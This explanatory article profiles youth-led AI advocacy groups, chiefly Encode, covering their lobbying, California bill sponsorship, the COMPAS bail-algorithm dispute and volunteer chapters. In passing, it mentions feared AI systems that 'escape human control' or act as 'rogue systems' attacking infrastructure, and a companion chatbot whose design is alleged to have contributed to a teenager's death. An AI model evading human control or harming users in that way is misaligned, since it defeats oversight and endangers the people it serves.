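# Youth-led organizations campaigning on AI risk and AI harms

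## Who the youth-led AI groups are and how they try to change policy

In youth-led advocacy groups on artificial intelligence (AI), students and young adults campaign for laws and company rules on the technology. Most documented groups are American, and most date from 2020 or later. Their concerns include the algorithms that some courts use in bail decisions, fake nude images of classmates, companion chatbots, and the possibility that very advanced systems will help someone build a biological weapon.

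An organization counts as youth-led if most of its founders and decision-makers are students or people under about 30. An adult-run group that works on behalf of young people does not count, even if teenagers speak for it in public. For example, Common Sense Media published *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, in which a young writer urges readers to contact their senators about AI law, but adults run the organization.

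A group may stop being youth-led as its founders grow older and it hires professionals, so the label "youth-led" needs a date. Encode, which a California high school student started in 2020, is the clearest case. In 2024, under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it called itself the world's "first and largest youth movement" for human-centered AI on its website and counted nearly 1,000 high school and college students as members. *Our Team*, its staff page, listed seven leaders in December 2024. Four had a current university beside their names, and one worked solely on the network of local chapters. By August 2026 Encode called itself "a small advocacy team". Its ten staff then included a general counsel and a senior policy counsel, and none had a title that mentioned chapters. The founder is still president and is in her early twenties. Encode gives no ages for the other nine, so it is unclear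 whether the group still meets the definition of youth-led.

Some of these groups also have closer ties to adult organizations than the term "youth-led" suggests. Two of the three student campaigners whom the editor Justin Hendrix interviewed for *Young Advocates for the California Age Appropriate Design Code* were also interns at Accountable Tech, an adult-run group that was pressing for the same bill. In *Tech accountability victories through kids safety*, Rice (2023) describes her job at Accountable Tech as working with youth leaders. These ties do not make the young people figureheads, but a reader who wants to know who makes the decisions has to look at staff lists and legal arrangements as well as at who is speaking.

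### Four kinds of group

Policy groups draft proposals and lobby legislators, usually on several AI subjects at once. Sneha Revanur founded one such group, Encode, in July 2020, at 15, to oppose a California ballot measure on algorithms in the justice system. Encode now works mainly on state and federal AI law. Sam Hiner founded another, the Young People's Alliance, in North Carolina in 2022. It had nine campus chapters there by October 2023, according to *Young People’s Alliance*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch. The alliance does not state an age range, but its advocacy director, Ava Smithing, took that job straight after graduating from college in May 2023, according to World Without Exploitation's *Ava Smithing*. In February 2026 the alliance still called itself a "bipartisan youth-led movement", and its work included a policy framework on human-like AI and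 a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a companion chatbot. A smaller organization, the Center for Youth and AI, or YouthAI, combines advocacy with research and also has young founders.

Online-safety coalitions began with social media and took up AI later. Design It For Us grew out of a 2022 campaign for the California Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on how companies design online products that children use. The coalition formed in March 2023 and says its co-chairs and organizing directors are 18 to 26 years old. In *We're demanding a better online world for everyone*, it claims 330 members and 18 member organizations. For its first two years, it was not a separate legal entity. InfluenceWatch reports that its name was a registered trade name of the North Fund, a left-of-center nonprofit. The coalition told supporters in a year-end email that it had become independent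 in 2025.

The LOG OFF Movement is older and less concerned with legislation. Emma Lembke started it during a digital advocacy program in the summer of 2020, around the start of her last year of high school, according to Student Life's *WU student wants you to log off* (2023). She is now co-executive director. The group calls itself youth-led but doesn't give ages, and most of its current work is essays by young writers and guides to healthier screen habits. It does little direct work on AI, but is included here because Lembke was among the first of these campaigners to testify in Congress.

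Campaigns by teenage victims often consist of a single student and a parent, with no organization behind them. They typically start when classmates use an app to make a sexual deepfake, a realistic nude or sexual image of a real person made without that person's consent. The student then asks a school, a state legislature or Congress to create a rule that didn't exist at the time.

University AI safety clubs are the fourth kind of group. Members meet to read and discuss research on the dangers of advanced AI, and many hope to work in the field. Most clubs teach and recruit more than they lobby, so any influence they have on law comes through their members' careers.

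### What they campaign about

Frontier AI, one of three terms that recur in all the campaigns, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws usually define it by the amount of computing power used to train a model and by the developer's revenue. One example is Anthropic's model Mythos. Revanur mentioned it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, when she explained why campaigners worry about models that companies use internally before any public release.

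Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from AI. For example, someone might use a model to develop a biological weapon, or a system might escape human control. Each law sets its own threshold for deaths or damage.

Present harms are injuries that AI already causes. Several of the groups went to court over the death of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after using the companion chatbot Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, argues in her lawsuit that the product's design and marketing make the company, its founders and Google responsible. Cases like this allow campaigners on present harms to bring a family to a hearing, while campaigners on catastrophic risk are asking legislators to act on an event that has not happened.

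### Routes to influence

Testimony is the most visible way these groups try to change policy. Lembke, then a college sophomore, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on February 14, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Emma Lembke* she described joining Instagram at 12, spending five to six hours a day on social media, and developing anxiety and disordered eating. She asked senators to regulate the companies "not just for my generation but with my generation". Testifying puts a witness's account in the public record and often in the news, but it doesn't give her a role in writing the bill.

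Youth-led AI groups lobby lawmakers with letters and phone calls, which work by volume. In May 2023 Encode sent Congress and the White House science office an open letter asking for more young people in AI policy discussions, as InfluenceWatch records, and its volunteers spent weekends running phone banks. In early 2026 the Young People's Alliance asked its followers to call their representatives and senators to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Because each legislator has only one vote, the California State Senate advises groups to have members all over the state contact their own legislators. Local chapters are useful for this, and they also do slower work. Encode's North Carolina chapter, made up of high school and college students, told the digital rights group EFF that it had run workshops, written policy memos and joined state and city legislative campaigns.

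Court filings need lawyers, which makes them hard for student groups. In April 2025, student attorneys at a law school clinic in Colorado prepared an *amicus curiae* brief in Garcia's case for Encode, Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance. Such a brief offers the judge an argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. The defendants had argued that the court should dismiss the case because a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression* (2025) explains the groups' reply that no American court had ever ruled such output categorically protected, so the judge should let the case proceed to the stage where the two sides gather facts. The brief took no position on who should ultimately win.

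Media work supports all of these. Members of the Young People's Alliance write opinion columns for regional newspapers, and Design It For Us tested the safety settings on Instagram's accounts for teenagers, which the *Washington Post* covered. Groups much more rarely have a formal role in writing a bill, but in the largest AI campaigns that role has mattered most.

### How a California bill moves, and where a sponsor sits

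In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A sponsor is an outside organization or person that proposes the idea, formally backs the bill and helps write and negotiate it. New Yorkers use "sponsor" for the legislator. For example, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, names State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores as the sponsors of a New York chatbot bill. Revanur mixes the two usages, calling a California bill's author its "sponsor" and her own organization a "cosponsor".

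Before a bill exists, its sponsor has to find a suitable legislator to author it and decide whether to hire lobbyists or use its own staff, according to advice for sponsors from the news site California Globe. The sponsor may provide just an idea or a full draft, but the Legislature's lawyers, the Office of Legislative Counsel, write the formal text either way. The bill then goes through up to twelve stages, which *How a Bill Becomes Law* (2026) lists in order.

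1. The author introduces the bill in one house, the Assembly or the Senate.
2. A policy committee considers the substance, and a fiscal committee considers the cost.
3. The whole house debates the bill and votes.
4. The second house repeats the same steps: policy committee, fiscal committee, floor.
5. If the second house has changed the text, the first house must agree to the changes. If it refuses, a conference committee from both houses looks for a common version.
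6. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it, or does nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature. A two-thirds vote of the Legislature can override a veto.

The governor normally has 12 days to decide on a bill, but has 30 days for the many bills passed at the end of a session, according to the City of Cupertino's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*.

A bill can change at almost every one of these points, and the sponsor can influence those changes. Opponents who want a clause removed ask the author, who can accept the change or resist it. The California State Assembly uses the term "hostile amendments" for changes that another member proposes without the author's support. The sponsor works with the author throughout. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former Capitol lobbyist, told the public broadcaster KQED that a sponsor may be drafting the legislation, writing the talking points and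 lobbying for the bill. An author weighing a concession has a strong reason to ask the sponsor first, since the sponsor often knows the subject better and will have to defend the result.

Revanur gave the same account from her experience at Encode, which co-sponsored two California bills on frontier AI. She said Encode's staff were present for many of the negotiations, a role that organizations usually do not get in other states. She also said that a great many decisions rested with the bills' author, Senator Scott Wiener. A sponsor has no vote, and its part in negotiations depends on the author's goodwill. Groups in other states do have some access to lawmakers. Common Sense Media (2026) says that it worked all year with New York's lawmakers and attorney general on the chatbot bill. But New York has no recognized status for that work, and so no public entry recording it.

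KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 67 percent of bills with a listed sponsor became law in the 2013–14 session, against 43 percent of all bills. The 43 percent includes sponsored bills, so the rate for bills without a listed sponsor was even lower. But this is weak evidence that sponsorship itself gets bills passed, because experienced groups choose bills they expect to win and would probably put money and lobbyists behind them under any system.

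### What "helped pass" means

Almost every group claims to have helped pass legislation, which can mean anything from writing a bill to posting in support of it. In its year-end email for 2025, Design It For Us told supporters that together they had "been able to pass" three laws, including California's SB 53, on frontier AI, and the federal Take It Down Act, on non-consensual intimate images. The email cited a news story about the law for SB 53 and the group's own endorsement for the Take It Down Act, which shows that the group supported the act but not that it helped pass it.

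Encode is more careful, at least about California. It says it "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53, but only that it "helped pass" the later New York and Illinois laws. Anyone can check whether Encode formally sponsored SB 53, but it is hard to check whether it helped pass any of these laws, because dozens of organizations work on a prominent bill, much of the bargaining is private, and each participant sees mainly its own part.

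The sponsor's name is the easiest evidence to find. It usually appears on the author's fact sheet and in the analyses that staff write for policy committees, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. The political scientist Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, used these listings to study how groups take part in lawmaking, which is otherwise difficult because the exchanges are private. However, KCET's *Do California Lawmakers Actually Write Our Laws?* points out that legislators may be reluctant to name an unpopular sponsor and that staff sometimes leave one out. A listing is therefore good evidence of a formal role, but a group may have had one without being listed. Whether or not a group is listed, the record does not show how much it changed.

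Successive versions of the text are better evidence for that. If a group publicly asked for a clause in March and the clause appeared in an amendment in May, the claim has some support. This method doesn't work when a group defends an existing clause, because keeping a clause produces no amendment. Revanur says, for example, that SB 53 covers models in internal use mainly because Encode resisted industry pressure to remove that part. The best remaining check is testimony from people who were present, especially the bill's author and staff, and preferably an opponent too. Legislators have reasons to be generous to allies, so a specific account ("they drafted this section") is much stronger evidence than thanks at a signing ceremony.

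Even a complete record of who did what would not show whether SB 53 would have passed anyway. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested to Revanur that the bill was an easier win because opinion had already shifted. She called the criticism fair, but said Encode's work on an earlier, vetoed bill had helped prepare the ground. That is plausible, but sponsor lists cannot confirm it.

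## How Encode moved from opposing a bail algorithm to campaigning on frontier AI

Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020 in response to a ballot measure, Proposition 25. Two years earlier, the Legislature had passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) to abolish cash bail, the money a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial. The bail industry forced a referendum, which put the law on hold until voters could decide. A yes vote on Proposition 25 would have brought SB 10 into force. Revanur wanted a no vote, which would cancel the law, because SB 10 would have replaced bail with software that estimates how risky a defendant is to release.

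This put her group on the same side as the bail industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who co-authored SB 10 and later authored the two frontier AI bills that Encode co-sponsored, was on the other side. He called the law's defeat "absolutely devastating", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020).

### How the tools score a defendant

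Under cash bail, each county has standard bail amounts. A defendant who can't pay can go to a bail company, which typically charges 10 to 15 percent of the bail, according to SPUR (2020), a Bay Area policy group. A defendant who does neither waits in jail.

SB 10 would have sorted people by risk instead. Jails would have had to release most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours. For most others, court or county staff would have used a tool to estimate their chance of missing a court date or committing a new offense. Staff would generally have had to release low-risk people before arraignment, the first court hearing, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Some medium-risk people could also have left before then, depending on each court's rules. High-risk people would have stayed in jail until the hearing.

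A risk-assessment tool turns facts about a person into a score and sorts it into a band. The Public Safety Assessment, used in San Francisco, considers nine factors, including age, past convictions and earlier failures to appear in court, according to a 2020 CalMatters article in Local News Matters. COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Its scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

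The COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race, but it covers whether a defendant's parent was ever jailed and how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. A tool can therefore treat racial groups differently without any data on defendants' race.

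SB 10 did not specify which data the tools should use. Each of California's 58 counties could have chosen its own tool, and judges would still have made the final decision.

### The dispute over racial error rates

Revanur's objection came from an investigation that, she said in Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, showed "staggering rates of racial bias in very similar algorithms". The investigation was ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). Its reporters took the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and checked whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years.

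Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted the errors in each direction. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 percent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. Mic's article misstates the first result by reporting that the tool labeled Black people as likely reoffenders at nearly twice the rate of white people. That figure applies only to people who did not go on to reoffend.

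Northpointe rejected the analysis. Later the same year, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected it, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that ProPublica had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or other supervision after a conviction. They also objected to merging the medium and high bands, to treating a difference in average scores as bias, and to reading too much into a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their main complaint was that the reporters had ignored the accepted test for bias, which is whether a given score predicts the same outcome for each group.

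When they ran that test on ProPublica's data, COMPAS did fairly well. In the low band, police rearrested 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants. The figures were 53 and 56 percent in the medium band. In the high band they were almost the same for both groups, at 73 and 75 percent.

Both findings can be true at once because the two groups had different rearrest rates, 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The table applies ProPublica's error rates to 100 people in each group. The figures are approximate because the two analyses used slightly different samples.

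| Per 100 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 52 | 39 |
| Rearrested, with a medium or high score | 37 | 20 |
| Not rearrested | 48 | 61 |
| Not rearrested, with a medium or high score | 22 | 14 |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |

The second-to-last row is close to the researchers' idea of fairness, and the last row is ProPublica's. A judge who wants to know what a score predicts will care more about the first, while a defendant who would not have reoffended will care more about the second. When the groups' rearrest rates differ this much, an imperfect tool that does well on one measure will usually do badly on the other.

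Arrests depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does, and neither calculation corrects for this. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool that accurately predicts arrests will carry that difference into decisions about release.

ProPublica's numbers were also only indirect evidence about Proposition 25, because they came from one tool in one Florida county. California Policy Lab's *Prop 25 Would Lead to More People Being Released Before Their Arraignments* estimated that the share of cases eligible for release before arraignment would rise from 44 to 59 percent in San Francisco and from 63 to 66 percent in Sonoma County. It also estimated that more high-risk defendants would stay in jail. But the Public Policy Institute of California found that Black people would be 12 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be held for an assessment,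 because they make up a disproportionate share of felony bookings.

Expert opinion was also moving against the tools. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, long a leading promoter of them, withdrew its support and wrote, "We made a mistake." The students' worry about bias was therefore serious. There was much weaker evidence for a broader claim that the law would keep more people in jail than cash bail did.

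### What the students can take credit for

Voters rejected the measure by 56.4 percent to 43.6 percent, or 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380, according to the final count in GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). Revanur and 15 other teenagers had written opinion columns, organized phone banks and held events. One volunteer, a high school student in Virginia, called California voters after seeing Revanur's Instagram posts, according to BusinessLIVE's *US youth activists fight for ‘algorithmic justice’*.

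Sixteen teenagers are very unlikely to have accounted for a margin of 2.1 million votes. The opposition had raised $10.2 million by mid-October, according to the California Secretary of State (2020), and $9.8 million of that went through a committee sponsored by the American Bail Association. After the vote, the president of a California bail agents' group told Capital & Main that his industry had "certainly prevailed".

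Money doesn't fully explain the result either, since the yes side had raised more, $13.4 million. The governor and the California Democratic Party also supported the measure, according to LAist's *Prop 25 Fails*, but it failed in most Democratic-leaning counties, including Los Angeles. Criticism from the left may have contributed, but so may fear of crime, and county totals can't show how much either mattered.

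Even the argument about biased algorithms did not depend on the students. It appeared in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, signed by the president of the state NAACP, a civil rights organization. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and Human Rights Watch also opposed the measure. Encode Justice, as the group was then called, claimed only to have "helped defeat" it in coalition with others, which is fair. The students' clear achievement was building an organization that continued after the election.

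### Bias and surveillance, 2020 to 2022

The group's early documents are about civil rights. On an undated early version of her personal website, Revanur described Encode Justice as "youth-powered" and listed its targets as bias, discrimination and surveillance. By 2021 its members were working on surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State, and were lobbying Congress for a national ban on facial recognition.

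When Mic profiled Encode Justice around the end of 2021, the group's home page stated that "algorithms are being used as tools of oppression". The group had 250 members and an executive team of 12 high school students and three college students. One of the team, Damilola Awofisayo, had joined partly because facial recognition software matched her name to someone else's picture, which made her miss the first week of a summer program.

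Besides fixing such errors, the group wanted a federal ban on government use of facial recognition, even if the software became perfect, because accurate surveillance would also threaten civil liberties. Revanur said such algorithms are "dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not".

### Revanur's change of view

Revanur explained the later change of direction in her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In 2020, she said, she expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, with criminal justice as the first example. She thought the main danger was that people would overestimate these systems and defer to biased or unreliable software because it was efficient. She now worries that society is underestimating what AI can do and failing to prepare.

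She describes her younger self as a skeptic about AI's capabilities. Friends who knew about her work had tried to convince her that advanced AI was dangerous, without much success. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in her first year of college, and daily use of language models changed her mind where no particular argument had. She felt "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been. She also says that starting in advocacy so young made it important to step back from the role at times and ask whether she was wrong.

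Her account fits the documents, where catastrophic risk appears only after ChatGPT's release, but it slightly oversimplifies the early years. The campaign against facial recognition already treated a highly capable system as a danger when a government used it against people. As her estimate of how powerful AI would become changed, so did the kind of harm she put first. The worry about handing over too much authority appears in both periods.

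Encode Justice first raised the risk of losing control of AI alongside its older concerns. A version of its home page from after July 2023 lists algorithmic bias, misinformation and job losses, and then "even larger-scale risks" from losing control of powerful systems. Encode Justice there called the choice between present harms and future threats a false one, and linked to a joint statement with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

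### The AI 2030 plan

*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, was the group's most detailed program. It listed 22 demands of governments and companies under five headings: trust and human connection, rights, the economy, autonomous weapons, and international cooperation. Its five authors, aged 19 to 22, wrote that Encode Justice had one thousand members, all under 25, and represented "millions of young people across the globe". Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

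Most of the plan is about harms that were already visible. Its longest list has nine demands, including ones on deepfakes, political advertising, labels on AI output and the right to refuse an embedded chatbot. The section on rights calls for public impact assessments and independent audits that compare how systems treat people of different races, genders and incomes. The section on the economy proposes a global retraining fund.

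The authors discuss catastrophic risk mainly in the last part of the plan, where they warn that new models might help people make biological weapons and that "rogue systems" might attack critical infrastructure. They call for a global authority to enforce safety standards and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware, and for an international research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also ask each government to track the training of foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many products), require evaluations of the most advanced ones, and make negligent developers liable. This last demand is the closest to the frontier AI bills that Encode later worked on.

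In an interview that Encode reposted, Revanur described the plan as a list for world leaders and also "a to-do list for us". She expected the global authority to take years and to meet resistance. Luke Drago, who co-wrote the plan, told the South China Morning Post that catastrophic risk was an area "primed for international cooperation" between the United States and China. In the same article, *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, Revanur said that members had faced "age bias" in how people saw their work.

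### The nuclear provision and a shorter name

The first federal law on the group's list of achievements concerns nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law on military policy, says the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the act to December 23, 2024.

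This law is modest. Its official title, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with "Sense of Congress", a label for statements of the legislature's opinion, and the quoted text declares a policy but sets no penalty. The law also covers much less than the treaty against autonomous weapons that the AI 2030 plan called for, and it still allows AI in early warning and communications systems.

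Encode has claimed a larger role in the provision over time. In its announcement of the law, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode said it "helped develop key aspects of the provision" with staff of the House and Senate armed services committees. By August 2026 its home page called the section "our provision" and said the provision established that AI "must never" compromise nuclear safeguards, although the law says "should not". The idea also had other supporters. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the requirement for human action with a policy of President Biden and China's president. Encode may well have shaped the text, but the claim that it did comes from Encode itself.

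The announcement uses the name Encode, while the AI 2030 plan seven months earlier used Encode Justice. Dropping "Justice" fits a move away from the group's first cause, but the home page is much stronger evidence of one. In August 2026 Encode warned there that AI could "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control", and did not mention algorithmic bias. Three of the eight "recent wins" it listed were frontier AI laws, and none concerned courts, hiring or facial recognition. The group had also narrowed its geographic focus, from advertising members on every inhabited continent as Encode Justice to promising "to make AI work for the American people".

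### Staff and funders

Encode's ten-person staff in 2026 looks much more like that of a policy organization than a student movement. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, has a law degree and has worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, clerked for two federal judges and advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Both previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group on catastrophic risk. Ben Snyder, a policy advisor, used to research biosecurity.

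Two other staff members have backgrounds in criminal justice, the field of Encode's earlier work, and in the Legislature, according to the biographies on Encode's website. Jesse Rothman, who manages coalitions, directed an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice. Seve Christian, the director of California policy, spent seven years on legislative staff in Sacramento and was the lead staffer on SB 53, the frontier AI bill that Encode sponsored.

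Encode's known funders have also changed. Early money came from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, according to *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile by InfluenceWatch, which accuses the group of seeking "censorship" of AI. In 2026 Encode named seven funders, including the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, and two that support work on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

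The donor list has no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show whether the newer donors gave before Encode changed its agenda, when their money could have drawn the group toward catastrophic risk, or only afterward. OpenAI later demanded information about the group's funding in a legal dispute.

### Is Encode still youth-led?

When Encode announced a court brief in 2025, it still counted itself among "youth advocacy organizations." Its 2026 home page doesn't use that label or give its leaders' ages, but the AI 2030 plan gives some of their ages. Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, who helped write the plan, were both 22 in May 2024 and are now Encode's co-executive directors. They and Revanur hold the three most senior posts, and all three are in their twenties.

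If those three make the main decisions, Encode still meets the definition of a youth-led organization, at least for now. But it no longer has the student membership that the label suggests. It was run by high school students in 2021 and, as of 2026, is run by young professionals with help from experienced lawyers. Seven of the ten staff work in Washington, D.C. A member quoted on the old home page had praised Encode Justice for also working at the grassroots when most AI policy organizations were "cloistered away in Silicon Valley or DC."

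The interviewer at 80,000 Hours made a similar point to Revanur, suggesting that with the public so angry about AI, the original grassroots approach might work better than a professional one. Revanur replied that networks of unpaid students were very hard to turn into political results, and that views on AI are too varied for her to claim to be "the voice of the people". Encode now prefers to bring in groups that already have firm positions, such as bereaved mothers, and let them speak for themselves. Her answer is reasonable, and it is also a criticism of the AI 2030 plan, in which Encode spoke for millions on the basis of one thousand members.

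Revanur's reply defends the method more than the choice of subject. Someone who joined in 2021 to ban facial recognition could agree that phone banks were inefficient and still regret that Encode's main campaigns are now about something else. Revanur would have to answer that person with the reason she gives for changing her own mind, which is that AI is becoming far more powerful than she once believed. People will find that reason more convincing if they think the catastrophic risks are likely.

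## Chapters in high schools and universities

In its early years, Encode did much of its local work through chapters, which were branches that unpaid students ran in a school, state or country. A volunteer chapter costs almost nothing to start and can reach places where a national group has no staff. But its members usually have little experience of government, and most leave within a few years.

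### How a chapter starts and what it does

Some chapter leaders joined because they had come across the technology themselves. In Boston University's *Kashyap*, an undated interview, Kashyap Rajesh recalls finding Encode Justice through a family friend after facial recognition software misidentified him at his high school. Deeksha Vaidyanathan, who later led the California chapter, found the group's work while researching police use of biometric technology for a debate championship, according to *Meet the Students Resisting the Dark Side of AI* (Mollenkamp, 2025). Other students joined by filling in a form. On *Our Chapters*, a web page still up in November 2025, Encode provided a map on which each pin linked to a chapter's volunteer form, and invited students with no pin in their area to start a chapter.

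New members seem to have learned mostly by doing the work. Rajesh told Metz in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a 2021 CNN article, that Encode Justice was pairing chapters to hold town halls and run email and phone campaigns, and arranging meetings with speakers from data and privacy groups. New members also learned from more experienced allies. In September 2021, members joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement for a week of action, urging people to ask local officials for a state ban on facial recognition in schools. Members also gave presentations on AI in policing, climate and healthcare, which Revanur said had reached more than 3,000 high school students.

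Rajesh led the Illinois chapter before becoming director of all the chapters, and kept in touch with more than 40 chapters over Zoom and Slack. Encode later put volunteers' duties in writing. Under the role descriptions it had online in November 2025, an "organizer" had to lead at least one policy report or memo on their own country, hold a minimum number of workshops, and respond to tasks from an education lead. A "supporter" only had to be a responsive contact who knew local technology policy, and neither role required getting a law or school rule changed.

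### The North Carolina chapter

Encode Justice North Carolina is a good example of a busy chapter. Its leader, Siri M., told EFF that most of the members were from the area around Research Triangle Park. Students who wanted less commitment than membership could fill in a survey about AI and surveillance at their schools, and their answers gave the chapter testimony to use in its campaigns.

The chapter and Paving Tomorrow, a national organization, taught a workshop on AI in policing. The chapter also wrote a memo for Encode Justice's project on state AI laws. The memo covered North Carolina's existing legislation, the interested parties and possible solutions, and was meant for legislators, other organizations and the press.

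Its most specific campaign was in the town of Cary, where members lobbied the council to pass an ACLU model bill on police surveillance. They had first won support from Emancipate NC, BSides RDU and the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups that the North Carolina chapter had joined. They also lobbied the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data privacy. Siri M. did not claim that either bill had passed.

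Vaidyanathan reported a clearer result in California. At her school, Dublin High School, some teachers allowed students to use AI and others banned it. She and the district's chief technology officer surveyed students and teachers, spent six months putting together a policy, and got it passed. She told Mollenkamp that no other school within 100 miles had a policy like it, and that it had inspired attempts at similar policies in Indiana, Philadelphia and Texas. It is unclear whether this was a chapter project or one of the independent projects she also ran. Either way, a school district is small enough for one persistent student to work directly with the official in charge.

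Graduation limits what a chapter can attempt. Vaidyanathan led the California chapter only until she finished high school. By August 2025 she was about to start at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted to keep working with Encode, while the leader of the Texas chapter was entering his last year of school. A national group can also promote its best volunteers, as Encode Justice promoted Rajesh, but the local chapter then has to find someone new who knows the officials. A student can finish six months of work on a school policy before leaving, but a state bill that fails and comes back two years later may need entirely new campaigners.

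### How many students belonged

The published counts of Encode's network appear to come from the group itself, including those given by outsiders such as EFF (2024).

| Date | Students | U.S. states | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2021 | About 250 | More than 35 | 25 | Metz |
| October 2023 | Over 600 | Over 40 | Over 30 | InfluenceWatch |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 | Over 40 | 30 | EFF |
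| November 2024 | Nearly 1,000 | Over 40 | 30 | Encode Justice |
| November 2025 | 1,300 | Over 40 | 30 | Encode |

The two counts from 2024 differ slightly, perhaps because one page was out of date. None of the sources defines membership or gives the number of active members. Even if all 1,300 members were active, they would average fewer than 20 per state or country, so a typical chapter was probably about the size of a school club.

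The chapters outside the United States mostly advised international bodies. The French chapter sent the European Commission recommendations on the G7's Hiroshima process, an effort by seven large democracies to agree on principles for AI. Encode also says its volunteers testified twice at United Nations negotiations in favor of a treaty on autonomous weapons and organized a conference in Nigeria. It does not say what any government did in response.

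### Why Encode gave up the volunteer model

The network ended quietly. Encode was still recruiting for chapters in November 2025, but Revanur spoke of the volunteers in the past tense in her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, Encode's staff page listed no one who ran chapters.

Revanur mainly complained that unpaid students seldom produced political results, even when they flooded a member of Congress with calls or turned out people in a particular state. She also did not want to exaggerate support "that might not actually be there", because many people have only a vague sense of what they think about AI. A better-run network might have produced more results, but it would still have risked exaggerating support, because students who choose to join a campaign on AI are unlikely to be typical of those who don't.

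Revanur's interviewer argued that public anger should now favor grassroots work. This is a serious objection, because Encode built its network when few voters were thinking about AI, and what was hard then may be easier now. But anger mainly helps with recruiting. A chapter full of angry students still needs a specific request and an official who can grant it, which is the step Revanur complained about.

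### Paid coaches and reading groups

The Young People's Alliance kept campus chapters but paid people to supervise them. *DC Campus Coordinator*, an undated job advertisement from the group, offered coaches $800 a month for about seven hours' work a week, or roughly $26 an hour. Each coach would meet online every week with each of five chapter leaders, help them set goals and plan events, and report their progress to management. A coach can pass on what a graduating leader knew, which addresses one weakness of Encode's model.

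*Howard Opens a Young People's Alliance Chapter*, an article in the student newspaper The Hilltop, reported that the alliance had 26 campus chapters across the country, up from the nine in North Carolina that InfluenceWatch counted in October 2023. At the coaching ratio in the advertisement, 26 chapters would need five or six coaches, who would cost a total of $4,000 to $4,800 a month.

Even with paid support, chapters can struggle to recruit students. Safiatou Doukoure, a founder of the chapter at Howard University in Washington, D.C., said she'd had trouble getting applicants because people became shy when she mentioned politics. The chapters also work on issues other than AI. Another Howard member listed AI alongside affordability and opportunity, and the chapter planned to start with issues at Howard. The chapter at the University of California, San Diego, registered in October 2025 and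 planned voter registration drives, debate parties and talks by legislators, according to UC San Diego (2025). Its statement of purpose does not mention AI. The alliance says it has registered voters and engaged "thousands" more on campuses, but this does not connect the chapters to any AI law.

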